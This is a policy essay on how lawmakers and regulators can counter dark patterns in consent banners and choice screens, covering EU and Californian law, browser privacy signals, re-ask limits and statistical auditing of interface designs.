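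Guidance can also settle questions that experiments have only raised, such as whether closing a banner counts as refusing. Since 2021, Italy's regulator has wanted banners to have a cross in the corner that closes them and leaves tracking off. This makes the law match what many people already think closing a banner does, and it gives them a one-click way to refuse that button colours can't hide.

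### Judging the effect, whatever the intent

California's privacy statute defines a dark pattern as an interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". An agreement obtained through one does not count as consent. Under the regulations, the company's intent is a factor but is not decisive. An interface may be a dark pattern even if the business didn't intend this effect, provided the business knows about it and doesn't fix it. Deliberate ignorance of the effect can also count against the business.

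This wording is well suited to regulating firms that choose designs by A/B testing. A regulator who has to prove intent needs evidence such as an email admitting that the firm wanted to confuse customers, and a firm that keeps whichever version wins its tests may never produce any. The provision on deliberate ignorance also gives firms less reason to avoid finding out whether a design confuses customers.

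The EU's Digital Services Act takes a similar approach. Article 25 bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. According to a recital, this covers distortion "on purpose or in effect".

The article's scope is much narrower than its language suggests. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that it covers only online platforms and excludes practices that fall under the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A newspaper's consent banner is therefore outside its scope, both because the newspaper's site is normally not a platform and because the GDPR already governs consent.

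Broad wording is also slow to enforce. In December 2025, two years after opening its investigation, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million in its first decision of this kind under the act. It imposed part of the fine because it considered the sale of blue checkmarks, which had once meant that an account was verified, to be deceptive. Proving that a truthful but lopsided design has materially distorted people's choices may well take longer than proving that a symbol is misleading.

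Unlike a list of banned designs, an effect test limits how much a firm can steer users, however many variants it tries. Suppose that 30% of visitors accept under the neutral design and that the regulator treats a steering effect above 5 points as substantial. The firm must then keep acceptance at or below 35%. If the regulator only banned specific designs, the firm could find stronger permitted ones by testing more.

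The firm will probably use the whole allowance. Neither California nor the EU has set a number, so a court has to decide what "substantial" or "materially" means. The parties will also argue about which neutral design to use for comparison, and that choice can change the measured effect a great deal.

An average can also hide a large effect on the people the rule was meant to protect. If a design raises acceptance by 60 percentage points among 5% of users and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is only 3 points. Overdraft coverage was similarly uneven, with a small group of customers paying most of the fees. A drafter who uses an effect test should therefore apply it to identifiable groups as well as to users as a whole.

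### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would put most of these wordings into one law. It would replace the 2005 directive, which each member state had to write into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly in all of them. According to its explanatory memorandum, an official review found that the principle-based approach of existing consumer law had worked for a diverse market but left gaps and legal uncertainty. Parliament and the Council of member states have yet to take positions, so all of it could change.

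Article 10 begins with a general ban on traders running an interface that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that will probably materially distort their economic behaviour. The word "likely" means a regulator need not show that the design has already misled anyone. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but applies to every trader with an online interface.

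The article also refers to a blacklist in Annex I of designs that are unfair in all circumstances. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the list has ten entries, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. Domínguez de Olazábal also mentions deliberately complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Two common evasions, adding effort and asking again, would therefore be unlawful without any need to argue about their effect.

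The Commission could add to this part of the list by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Until now, only the full legislative process could change the directive's blacklist. The new procedure would still take months, so the list would always lag behind new designs, but a design that spread through a popular template could become illegal everywhere without a new law.

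Article 29 bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the act's chapter on digital fairness. The Digital Markets Act has applied a similar anti-circumvention clause to the largest platforms since 2024. Breaking the new chapter's rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in cases it handles itself.

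Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power to update the list, which they had proposed in earlier work. But they object that it covers only digital practices. They want the Commission to be able to update the whole blacklist, so that the law does not depend on the technology a trader uses. The American overdraft case supports their view, because several of the ways banks signed people up for the fees, such as stamped reply cards and staff beside the cash machines, involved no website.

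The power to update the list may face a constitutional limit. EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for Parliament and the Council, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether new outright bans count as essential elements. A company affected by an addition to the list would have a strong reason to challenge it on this ground.

EDRi's response is also mixed. Domínguez de Olazábal praises the blacklist because it gives companies clear boundaries, but criticises the act because it would mainly require companies to provide an off switch for addictive features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of the cookie banner, in which companies make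 the controls tiresome and then cite people's annoyance as a reason to weaken the law. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak has made the same comparison, as Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, has argued that many adults like some of these features, such as the streaks that count how many days in a row they have exercised or practised a language. She says an off switch, which must be "very visible", would leave the choice to them. This is a fair point about streaks, but a less persuasive reason to have the features on by default, since people who like a feature can also switch it on. "Very visible" is also a vague requirement, given what happened with consent banners.

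Domínguez de Olazábal raises a further problem with any law that combines specific duties with a general ban. A company accused of manipulation could defend itself by saying that it had provided the off switch, as the law required. The drafter can prevent this by adding a sentence stating that compliance with a specific duty doesn't excuse a breach of the general ban.

Article 29 might not stop the one-euro trial. A regulator could call the trial an attempt to undermine the rule on free trials, but the company would reply that lawmakers chose to regulate free trials and that its trial is not free, so there is nothing to circumvent. An anti-circumvention clause protects a rule's purpose, and when the law doesn't state that purpose, the company can infer it from the rule's narrow scope. Busch wants lawmakers to change the scope itself, which is safer.

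There is also disagreement about how to define vulnerability. The draft would let authorities judge a practice by its effect on people whose judgment is impaired by disability, age, credulity or a sufficiently grave misfortune or circumstance. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that those circumstances can be ordinary, since money worries, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. A test that requires grave misfortune would miss most people who are simply tired.

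Before the proposal appeared, the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, had suggested strengthening the broad standard instead. Under the rule in its policy brief, a trader would explicitly breach its professional duty by exploiting "digital asymmetry", roughly the advantage a company gets from knowing its users and controlling what they see. The rule would cover designs that aren't on any list, including ones a company tailors to each person. But regulators would again have to carry out the long assessments that EDRi complains about, so the rule works better as a supplement to the blacklist than as a replacement.

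### Comparing the wordings

The table sets each wording against the evasions that researchers have found in practice.

| Evasion | Open standard | Ban on named designs | Equal-effort rule | Effect test | Anti-circumvention clause with updatable list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering within the permitted layout | Covered, but hard to prove | Covers listed designs only | Stops extra steps; labels escape | Covered above the threshold | Covered, and the regulator can list new designs |
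| Moving effort to a later step | Covered, but hard to prove | Covers listed designs only | Covered if the count runs to the end | Covered if the test follows people to the end | Covered |
| Asking again after a refusal | Covered, but hard to prove | Covered if listed | Escapes | Covered if the test spans several visits | Covered |
| Charging for refusal | Regulators disagree | Covered if listed | Escapes unless money counts as effort | Depends on whether refusing is free in the comparison | Depends on the stated purpose |
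| Claiming that no consent is needed | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Covered only if the clause extends to scope |
| Recording a refusal and tracking anyway | Already a violation | Not a design question | Not a design question | Missed if the test counts only clicks | Already a violation |

Better wording will not prevent the practice in the last row. A company that tracks people after they refuse is already breaking the law, and only inspection and penalties will stop it.

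The other rows suggest combining the wordings. An equal-effort rule and a list of banned designs can deal with most cases easily, while an effect test and an anti-circumvention clause discourage companies from looking for gaps. To keep the broad parts fair, a regulator could order changes the first time it objects to an unlisted design, and fine only companies that use a listed design or ignore the order.

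The model clause below follows that plan. Its first paragraph states the purpose so that a company cannot infer a narrower one. The phrase "at no cost" forbids charging for refusal. A legislature that wants to allow paid alternatives would have to replace it with a price limit. A clause for consent banners could also set a minimum interval before a site asks again, or require sites to obey a preference signal that people set once in their browser.

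> (1) A party may carry out [the activity] only if the person it affects has freely chosen it. This clause exists so that anyone who would refuse if both answers were equally easy to give can refuse without disadvantage and have that refusal respected. (2) Refusing or withdrawing must take no more steps, time or attention than accepting, counted from when the person first sees the question until the answer takes effect. (3) The party must not use a design that makes people, or any identifiable group of them, materially more likely to accept than the neutral comparison design published by [the regulator]. A breach does not require intent. (4) The designs in the annex always breach this clause. [The regulator] may add to the annex after public notice. A party may not rely on a design's absence from the annex, or on its own compliance with part (2), as a defence. (5) The party must not defeat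 the purpose of this clause in any other way, such as by asking repeatedly, disadvantaging people who refuse, or reclassifying the activity so that it appears to need no choice. (6) When a person refuses or withdraws, the party must stop the activity and ensure that everyone acting on its behalf stops too.

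## Taking the question out of the optimizer's hands

A website that needs consent normally writes its own request, so every rule about wording or layout leaves it something else to adjust. Lawmakers can instead have someone else design the request, limit how often a site may make it, or remove the need for it.

### Signals sent by the browser

A preference signal is a setting that a person chooses once in a browser or device, which then automatically sends that choice to every site they visit. The first well-known one was Do Not Track, which several browsers adopted from about 2011. It added a line to each page request indicating that the user did not want to be tracked. The advertising industry ignored it, as Dachwitz (2026) recalls in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*.

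Advertisers could ignore the Do Not Track signal because no law made them obey it. Advertisers, browser makers and privacy groups spent years trying to write a common standard, but could not agree on what counted as tracking. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that a setting users had not chosen did not express their preference, and Yahoo said it would disregard the signal from that browser. The standards group closed in 2019.

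Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is technically almost the same as Do Not Track. The browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request, and the site's software should read it and treat the visitor as having opted out of the sale and sharing of their data. The visitor doesn't have to answer a question on the site, so the site has no opt-out button to hide. The main difference from Do Not Track is that some laws require businesses to obey Global Privacy Control.

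*E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* (Heer, 2026) reports that five American states require businesses to respect Global Privacy Control. The count rises to twelve if it includes every state whose privacy law requires businesses to honour a universal opt-out signal, sometimes with conditions: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Oregon and Texas.

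California enforces the requirement. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case that the state's attorney general brought partly over its website ignoring the signal. Such violations are fairly easy to find because an investigator can switch the signal on and see which trackers still load.

Few people send the signal, however, because the most popular browsers have not offered it as a built-in setting. Heer lists Brave, DuckDuckGo and Firefox as the browsers that support it, and reports that work is under way for Apple's Safari and for Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome. A California law will require browsers to include such a setting from January 2027.

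The signal would not solve Europe's banner problem by itself. It carries a single value and was designed for laws that allow data sales until someone objects, whereas European law requires consent before a site stores most cookies. A May 2026 study cited in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) found that the signal could reduce the number of European banners but not eliminate them unless lawmakers clarified the rules. The Vienna University of Economics, with noyb and other groups, developed an alternative, Advanced Data Protection Control, which also lets users give a particular company consent for a particular purpose.

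### The EU dispute over Article 88b

In its *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments to EU digital law published on 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed making such signals binding in Europe. According to *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, Article 88b would require websites and apps to accept answers sent automatically, and browser makers to let users send them. Users could still answer differently for each website. News media would be exempt, because the Commission did not want to endanger the advertising that pays for journalism.

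Google wanted the article deleted and warned, in a passage Heer quotes, that keeping it "risks anchoring the Omnibus to a proven-failed architecture". Do Not Track is the obvious precedent for such a failure, and Germany has a more recent one. Its law created a framework for services that manage people's consent but let websites ignore the choices people made, and Dachwitz reports that the data protection commissioner has certified only one such service. Both schemes were voluntary for websites, and they show that sites disregard a signal when they are free to, which is a reason to make it binding.

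Google's economic argument is more substantial. In a lobbying paper, Google predicted that setting consent in the browser would cut consent rates by 60% to 65% and cost European businesses €40 billion to €50 billion a year in advertising revenue. The forecast comes from a study Google commissioned. The paper puts acceptance of European website banners at roughly 70%, so the predicted cut would lower it to about 25% to 28%.

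The forecast is based on Apple's experience. Since 2021 it has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, using a prompt whose buttons Apple controls. About 78% of users refuse. Google attributes this to the "centralised nature" of the prompt, arguing that people say no when a request is detached from a service they know and trust. But the prompt appears separately inside each app, so people know which service is asking. Apple's requirement did change who designs the buttons, taking that choice away from the app. The wording probably matters too, since Apple's prompt uses the word "track", and that word greatly increased refusals in the French banner experiment.

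If Google's forecast is right, about 42 to 45 of every 100 visitors accept website banners but would not accept through a browser. Some of them might agree to a request from a site they trust if it explained what their data pays for. Others accept out of habit or because the banner steers them. The forecast can't separate these groups, so it is better evidence of how much money depends on the current design than of what users want.

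Google also argued that one setting cannot express what people want, citing a CNIL survey in which 69% of users said they do not make the same privacy choices on every service. noyb replied that Google had assumed a central "kill switch", although the Commission's proposal allowed consent for each website and purpose. This answers Google's objection, but people who decide site by site would still have to answer many questions. A signal would save the most time for people who want to refuse nearly everywhere.

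The Polish business association Lewiatan (2026) accepts that a signal may work for a general "no", but doubts that it can give a legally valid "yes", because the GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed. This is a good argument against a browser button that accepts tracking everywhere, but a weaker one for deleting the whole article, since lawmakers could make general refusals binding and require anyone who wants consent to request it for a specific purpose.

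Other companies worried about who would gain control. Alliance Digitale (2026), an advertising trade body, warned that moving users' choices to browsers would strengthen large integrated platforms, and the media group Bertelsmann feared new digital gatekeepers. Governments mainly feared that news publishers would lose advertising revenue, according to Tech Policy Press' *Digital Omnibus proposal could finally end Europe's cookie banner problem*. The media exemption was meant to prevent this, but Google argued it would not work. An advertisement for running shoes on a newspaper's site, for example, may depend on data from a running club's site, which would have to obey the signal.

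On 18 June 2026 a compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, dropped Article 88b, after Germany, France and Poland had pushed for its removal. The text still required sites to let users refuse with a single click and barred them from asking again for the same purpose within six months, as PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* reports.

In September, 19 civil society groups, businesses and academic centres asked EU lawmakers to restore the article. noyb's *Open Letter* (2026) argues that Europe has no technical reason to keep its banners, since tracking is already illegal without consent, browsers already send websites a user's preferred language, and California already enforces a privacy signal. The signatories include BEUC, EDRi and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. Another signatory, Kobler, is a Norwegian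 company that sells advertising based on page content, so it stands to gain if tracking declines.

The campaign's figures need as much caution as Google's. The campaign states on its website, Kill the Cookie Banner, that up to 90% of people say yes to banners although only about 3% want to be tracked. The 3% figure is hard to reconcile with the French survey, in which about half of respondents were comfortable sharing their data without knowing the purpose.

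On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed the position announced in the Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). It deletes Article 88b, as well as Article 88a, which would have moved the cookie rules into the GDPR. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the text instead keeps the older ePrivacy Directive, lists six purposes for which cookies need no consent, and requires sites to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Germany wanted an assessment of the economic effects first.

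None of this is law yet. The Council says talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Rudl expects that in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and in October *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. Parliament could therefore bring the signal back into the negotiations.

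### Limits on asking again

A limit on repeat requests still lets the website design the question but gives it fewer chances to ask. California makes businesses wait at least 12 months before asking someone who has opted out to opt back in. The Digital Markets Act lets the largest platforms ask for consent for the same purpose only once a year, and Italy's data protection authority wants websites to wait six months before asking again.

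The length of the wait makes a large difference. Suppose again that people who want to refuse have a 10% chance of accepting each time a site asks, and that the site stops asking once they accept. The table shows what happens over two years if the site asks on the first visit and then as often as the rule permits.

| Minimum wait | Requests in two years | People who wanted to refuse but have accepted |
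|---|---|---|
| No limit, weekly visits | up to 104 | almost 100% |
| 3 months | 8 | 57% |
| 4 months | 6 | 47% |
| 6 months | 4 | 34% |
| 12 months | 2 | 19% |

In this example, the Council's cut in the wait before sites can ask again, from six months to four, adds 13 percentage points of unwanted acceptances. Germany wanted three months, with exceptions that would let sites ask even sooner.

The figures rise over time because a refusal expires while an acceptance lasts. Rudl reports that the Council's four-month wait would apply after both acceptances and refusals, whereas Rijo mentions only refusals. Either way, a site that already has consent has no reason to ask again when the wait ends. To treat the two answers equally, a rule would have to make consent expire on the same schedule as refusal.

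If a rule bars sites from asking again too soon after a refusal, a site can deliberately break it and blame the visitor for clearing the cookie that recorded the refusal. If the rule covers only requests "for the same purpose", the site can also get around it by describing its purpose slightly differently. A signal stored in the browser prevents the cookie excuse, because the browser sends the refusal again on each visit.

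### Defaults and bans

A protective default works only if the party that wants a different answer can't easily talk people out of it. American overdraft rules set such a default, but banks could keep asking customers to give it up.

The Digital Services Act bans some targeted advertising even when users consent to it. Online platforms may not target advertisements by using sensitive data, such as religion or health, to profile people, and they may not show advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. Platforms therefore gain nothing by testing ways to obtain consent for these advertisements.

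Platforms can still look for gaps in a ban. The act does not require them to collect extra data to find out who is a minor, so a platform that avoids learning its users' ages may continue to show minors targeted advertisements. A ban also takes the option away from people who would have chosen it with full understanding, so it is easiest to justify where few people would knowingly agree or where the harm is serious.

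Lawmakers can also make the question unnecessary by allowing the activity without consent, as the Council proposes for six kinds of cookies. These include cookies for measuring a site's audience, keeping a device secure and measuring advertisements matched only to the page. On its own website, the Council offers visitors a choice between "I accept all cookies" and "I accept only necessary cookies", and says the optional ones produce anonymous statistics. If the exemption for measuring audiences covers those statistics, the Council could remove this banner.

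Many people would probably accept that trade, since counting visitors is less intrusive than following them across the web. But each exemption gives companies a reason to describe other tracking as audience measurement or security. Regulators would then spend less time judging banners and more time checking what cookies do, which visitors can't see.

### Choice screens

Some questions can't be removed because the user needs one of the options, such as a browser on a phone. In these cases, regulators have sometimes required a choice screen, which lists competing products in a layout that the company with the most to gain can't design however it likes.

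In 2009 Microsoft settled a European competition case by promising to show Windows users a selection of browsers. The screen appeared in early 2010 and listed the five leading browsers first, in random order. Rob Weir, a software engineer at IBM, tested the order and found that when the screen was opened in Internet Explorer, Microsoft's browser landed in fifth place about half of the time, when a random order would have put it there 20% of the time.

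The cause was a common programming mistake. Microsoft's code used a sorting routine, which orders a list by repeatedly comparing two items, but decided each comparison with the equivalent of a coin flip. If the routine makes at most *n* comparisons, the probability of every possible order is a whole number divided by 2ⁿ. One fifth can't be written that way, so this method can't give five browsers equal chances, and some sorting routines make the bias large. The error did not obviously favour Microsoft, which soon fixed it. But an outsider had found it, and a bias of only a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

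From May 2011 to July 2012, an updated version of Windows 7 left out the browser choice screen, and about 15 million users never saw it. The European Commission had relied on Microsoft's own reports about whether it was complying. Microsoft blamed a technical error, and in 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million.

Google found a legal way to profit from a similar screen. In 2020, after a separate competition case, it began showing new Android users in Europe a choice of search engines, and auctioned its rivals' places on the screen. An auction favours the engines that earn the most from each user, so it disadvantaged those that collected less data or gave away their profits. Google dropped the auction in 2021 after criticism from rivals and discussions with the Commission.

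Since March 2024 the Digital Markets Act has required choice screens for browsers on iPhones, and for browsers and search engines on Android phones. Mozilla reported that daily users of its Firefox browser on iPhones and iPads then rose by 99% in Germany and 111% in France. These figures come from a competitor, and a small product can double its users while the market hardly changes. They still suggest that some people had been using Safari because it came with the device.

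The Commission also investigated whether Apple's first version of the screen gave users a real choice. Apple changed the design, for example by putting the chosen browser in Safari's place on the home screen, and the Commission closed the case in 2025. The icon's placement matters because someone who picks Firefox but keeps seeing Safari's icon may go back to using Safari.

An American field experiment suggests that a choice screen will not shift many people away from a product they know. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues required people who used Google on their computers to choose between search engines. This raised the market share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. When the researchers instead changed the default to Bing, many people did not switch back, which the researchers attribute largely to inattention. Among users who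 accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it.

The choice screen may have worked despite its small effect, because a choice requirement is meant to let people choose, and they may knowingly choose the market leader. But the people who kept Bing after two weeks show that a familiar product also benefits when users never compare it with anything else, and a fair screen can't correct for that.

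### Who controls the new question

All of these measures except a ban leave someone in control of a setting, a default or a screen, and they may also be an optimizer. Google earns most of its money from advertising and makes Chrome, the most widely used browser. Apple sells advertising too, and US court records show that Google paid it about $20 billion in 2022, mainly to be the default search engine in Safari. Either company could test different positions for a privacy setting and keep the one that best protects its revenue.

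Apple's tracking prompt illustrates the risk. Apple wrote a separate prompt, without the word "track", for its own personalised advertising. In a comparison cited in Google's paper, 25% of people agreed to Apple's prompt and 13% agreed to the one that other companies had to use. The two prompts covered different uses of data, so wording may not explain the whole difference. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the system. It found, among other problems, that users had to consent twice to other companies' tracking but refuse only once.

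Websites may also pressure people to change the answer their browser sends. Google's paper predicts that some sites would respond to Article 88b by requiring visitors to change their settings before they could read anything. The browser would then send a "yes" that the site had obtained by blocking access, so a binding signal needs a rule against making access depend on the visitor's answer.

EDRi (2026) asked that signals apply widely and under strict conditions, so that they don't create new layers of tracking. The law could fix the setting's wording and default, require browser makers to treat their own advertising like everyone else's, and let people use an independent program to send the signal. Enforcing this would be easier than policing banners, because a regulator can inspect a handful of browsers by hand after every update but can't do the same for millions of websites. The regulator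 would still have to check whether websites obey the signal, because a browser can't stop a company from ignoring a refusal.

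## Auditing the outcome instead of the interface

To find out whether a choice requirement works, a regulator must check the answers people give as well as the design. The cheapest methods record only what a design looks like. Stronger methods measure how it affects people, but they cost more or need the firm's cooperation.

### Counting clicks and seconds

Cass Sunstein, who with Thaler used "sludge" to mean excessive friction, has proposed "sludge audits", in which organisations measure the effort their own procedures demand. For a choice requirement, the auditor measures the effort of both answers by having one tester accept and another refuse. Each tester records every click, page, form field and second from when the question appears until the answer takes effect. The testers should be new to the site, because someone who knows where the refuse link is will find it sooner than an ordinary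 visitor.

Programs can do this counting on thousands of sites. UMBRA, which Singh, Jin and Kim describe in *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026), finds the consent banner, sorts its buttons by function, clicks through each route and records the cookies at every stage. It flags a site if refusing takes more clicks than accepting. On 500 sites the researchers had labelled by hand, this check was right 97.4% of the time, and accuracy for six other patterns ranged from 92.4% to 99.4%.

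High accuracy can mean little, though. The 99.4% is for spotting banners that don't explain in plain language what a cookie is, and 490 of the 500 sites had that fault, so a program that flagged every site would have scored 98%. The researchers also labelled the sites from snapshots that UMBRA had taken, so a banner it failed to capture probably did not count as an error. UMBRA found banners on 45% of the EU sites it loaded, while Grossman and colleagues, who labelled screenshots by hand, found them on 68%. The two studies chose different sites, so missed banners may explain only part of the gap.

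An earlier program, which Soe and colleagues trained on 300 news sites in 2022, did much worse. It was right between 50% and 72% of the time, depending on the dark pattern. It scored best on nagging, but human reviewers had agreed that 229 of the 300 sites had none, so answering "no nagging" every time would have been right about 76% of the time. The reviewers disagreed more often than not about which dark pattern a banner contained, and a program trained on inconsistent labels can't be much more accurate than the labels.

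Click counts also miss visual tricks. Grossman and colleagues used a computer vision model that scores each pixel from 0 to 255 for how strongly it attracts the eye, then combined the pixel scores into a score for each button. They counted a banner as manipulative if "accept" scored at least 7% higher than the other buttons. Nobody has measured the smallest difference in this score that people notice, so they based the threshold on other visual tasks, where the smallest noticeable difference ranges from 1.6% for contrast to 6.8% for size. They did not test whether banners above the threshold get more acceptances. Since button colours had so little effect in the experiments, a high score is only a reason to test a banner.

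AI agents can follow procedures that differ from site to site, which fixed programs handle badly. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) tested a GPT-5 agent that had to work out how a Californian could ask data brokers for a copy of their own data. On 100 sites that people had already examined, the agent's verdicts on eight dark patterns were 86.7% accurate. It found 74% of the patterns that the reviewers had found, but only 40.5% of the cases of hidden information, such as disguised links or text inside sections that a visitor must expand.

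These figures leave out the sites where the agent didn't finish. Its software reported success on 95% of the 100 sites, but a stricter check by the researchers put the rate at 87%. On 356 further sites, the rate under the stricter check was 79%. If the unfinished sites have as many dark patterns as the rest, the agent would find only about 59% of the patterns on the further sites (0.79 × 0.74). The real share could be lower, because in about a tenth of the failures the agent never found a way to submit a request, which the company may have hidden.

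People find this work hard too. Two trained reviewers first scored 0.52 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussing their differences, they scored 0.74 on a new set of sites. An auditor who relies on such judgments should therefore have at least two people make them independently, and should publish how often they agreed.

Inspectors also need to know which companies receive data after a visitor answers the banner. Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, compared crawlers with 26 people on the same pages. Conventional crawlers recorded 58% to 68% of the tracking companies that the people encountered, and AI agents recorded 82% to 87%. But only about half of what the agents recorded also appeared in the people's visits. One likely reason is that at least one agent often accepted consent banners,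 after which more tracking scripts loaded. A regulator who used such an agent carelessly could accuse a site of tracking that visitors would not encounter if they refused consent.

### Comparing the design with a neutral one

Inspecting an interface can show that refusing takes five clicks, but not how many people give up before the fifth. An auditor can measure how much the design steers users by running a randomised test. Firms already use this method, known as A/B testing, to find profitable designs, and regulators can use it to help find unlawful ones. Luguri and Strahilevitz have proposed writing such tests into FTC consent decrees, the settlements in which a firm accepts years of supervision.

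They also want a numerical limit on how far a design may raise acceptance, possibly double the rate under a neutral design. If a design more than doubles that rate, more than half of the acceptances come from people who would have refused the neutral design, which matches the "more likely than not" standard of proof in civil cases. Even the mild design in their first experiment would have failed this test. However, no design can double an acceptance rate that starts above 50%, so any banner in the French experiment, where 83% accepted the neutral version, would pass. A limit in percentage points therefore suits consent banners better.

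The number of people needed depends on what the auditor wants to show. Suppose that 30% accept under the neutral design, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,370

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the probability of detecting a real difference. The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people.

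Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that there is none. With 200 people per group, this test would miss a real five-point effect about four times in five. Even if exactly 30% accepted in both groups, the result would be compatible with anything from a nine-point fall to a nine-point rise. A firm could therefore look innocent by running a small test.

The regulator can prevent this by making the firm show that its steering effect is below a limit, say five points. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, the one-sided relative of an equivalence test. The firm passes only if the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, calculated on one side, is below five points. If the design has no effect at all, an 80% chance of passing requires:

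people per group = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (2 × 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,040

Suppose the firm tests 1,040 people per group. If 30% accept under the neutral design and 31% under the one in use, the upper end of the confidence interval is 4.3 points and the firm passes. At 32%, the upper end is 5.3 points and the firm fails, although the measured effect is only two points. A small sample now makes the firm more likely to fail, and so does a design whose effect is close to the limit.

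| What the test should show | True steering effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| That the design steers people | 5 points | 1,370 |
| That steering is below 5 points | 0 points | 1,040 |
| That steering is below 5 points | 2 points | 2,940 |
| That steering is below 5 points | 4 points | 26,900 |

A busy website can get these numbers from its own traffic. A regulator could require it to show the neutral design to a random 1% of visitors at all times, or about 10,000 people a day on a site with a million daily visitors. Because the firm runs the software, the auditor should check that the split is random. Chance would rarely move the daily count by more than about 200. If the firm records only 9,400 people in the neutral group, some visitors are missing, and they may be the ones who refused.

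The auditor also has to decide how to count people who leave without answering. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a 2022 presentation to California's privacy agency, Strahilevitz reports that 11.1% of participants who saw the aggressive design quit the survey. Counting them as refusals instead of excluding them lowers the acceptance rate under that design from 42% to 37%. Either method is defensible, but the choice changes the measured steering effect by about five points, so the auditor should make it before seeing any data.

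### Asking people what they agreed to

A randomised comparison shows how many people gave each answer, but not whether they understood it. The simplest check is to ask them what they have just done. In their second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz asked some participants whether they would "prefer not to decline" the identity-theft protection. A third of them (33.4%) answered yes, which meant accepting it. In answer to a single follow-up question, only half of those people said they had accepted the protection. The rest had signed up without realising it.

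Asking people how they feel is less useful, because they can't easily report an influence they haven't noticed. Strahilevitz reports that participants rated how free they had felt to refuse at an average of 6.2 on a seven-point scale with plain buttons and 5.8 with the mild design, even though the mild design had more than doubled acceptance.

Asking people whether they would make the same choice again has a similar weakness. In the second experiment, 73.7% of participants said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel the plan after the free month. Strahilevitz thinks far fewer would have cancelled, because people forget or put it off.

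A better method is to let people reverse the decision and count how many do. Take the earlier example, in which 30 of every 100 visitors accept under the neutral design and 52 accept under the one in use. A week later, everyone who accepted sees two equal buttons, one to continue and one to stop. Suppose 3 of the 30 stop and 16 of the 52 do. The design in use produced 22 extra acceptances and 13 extra reversals, so about 59% of the people it added changed their minds once stopping was easy. This calculation assumes that everyone who would accept under the neutral design would also accept under the one in use.

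Many people will ignore the second question, so a low reversal rate doesn't show that they are content. But inertia affects both groups, so a difference in their reversal rates is still evidence that the design led people to accept when they didn't want to. The auditor should write the second screen, since a firm that controls it can influence the reversals too.

### Making firms prove that customers understand

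Regulators can also make passing any of these tests a condition of doing business. Lauren Willis, whose work on overdraft fees showed how banks got around a default, proposed this in her 2015 article *Performance-Based Consumer Law*. She argues that firms with modern testing methods can easily get around rules about disclosure and design, so regulators should instead set performance standards for what customers understand, or for whether they use products that suit them, much as emissions standards limit pollution.

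At the time, the American consumer finance regulator was improving its official disclosures by testing them repeatedly in the laboratory. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on the CFPB and Consumer Comprehension*, Willis objected that disclosures that do well in experiments will still fail "when studies end and marketing begins". The banks that put their sales pitch for overdraft coverage in separate documents had used marketing in much the same way.

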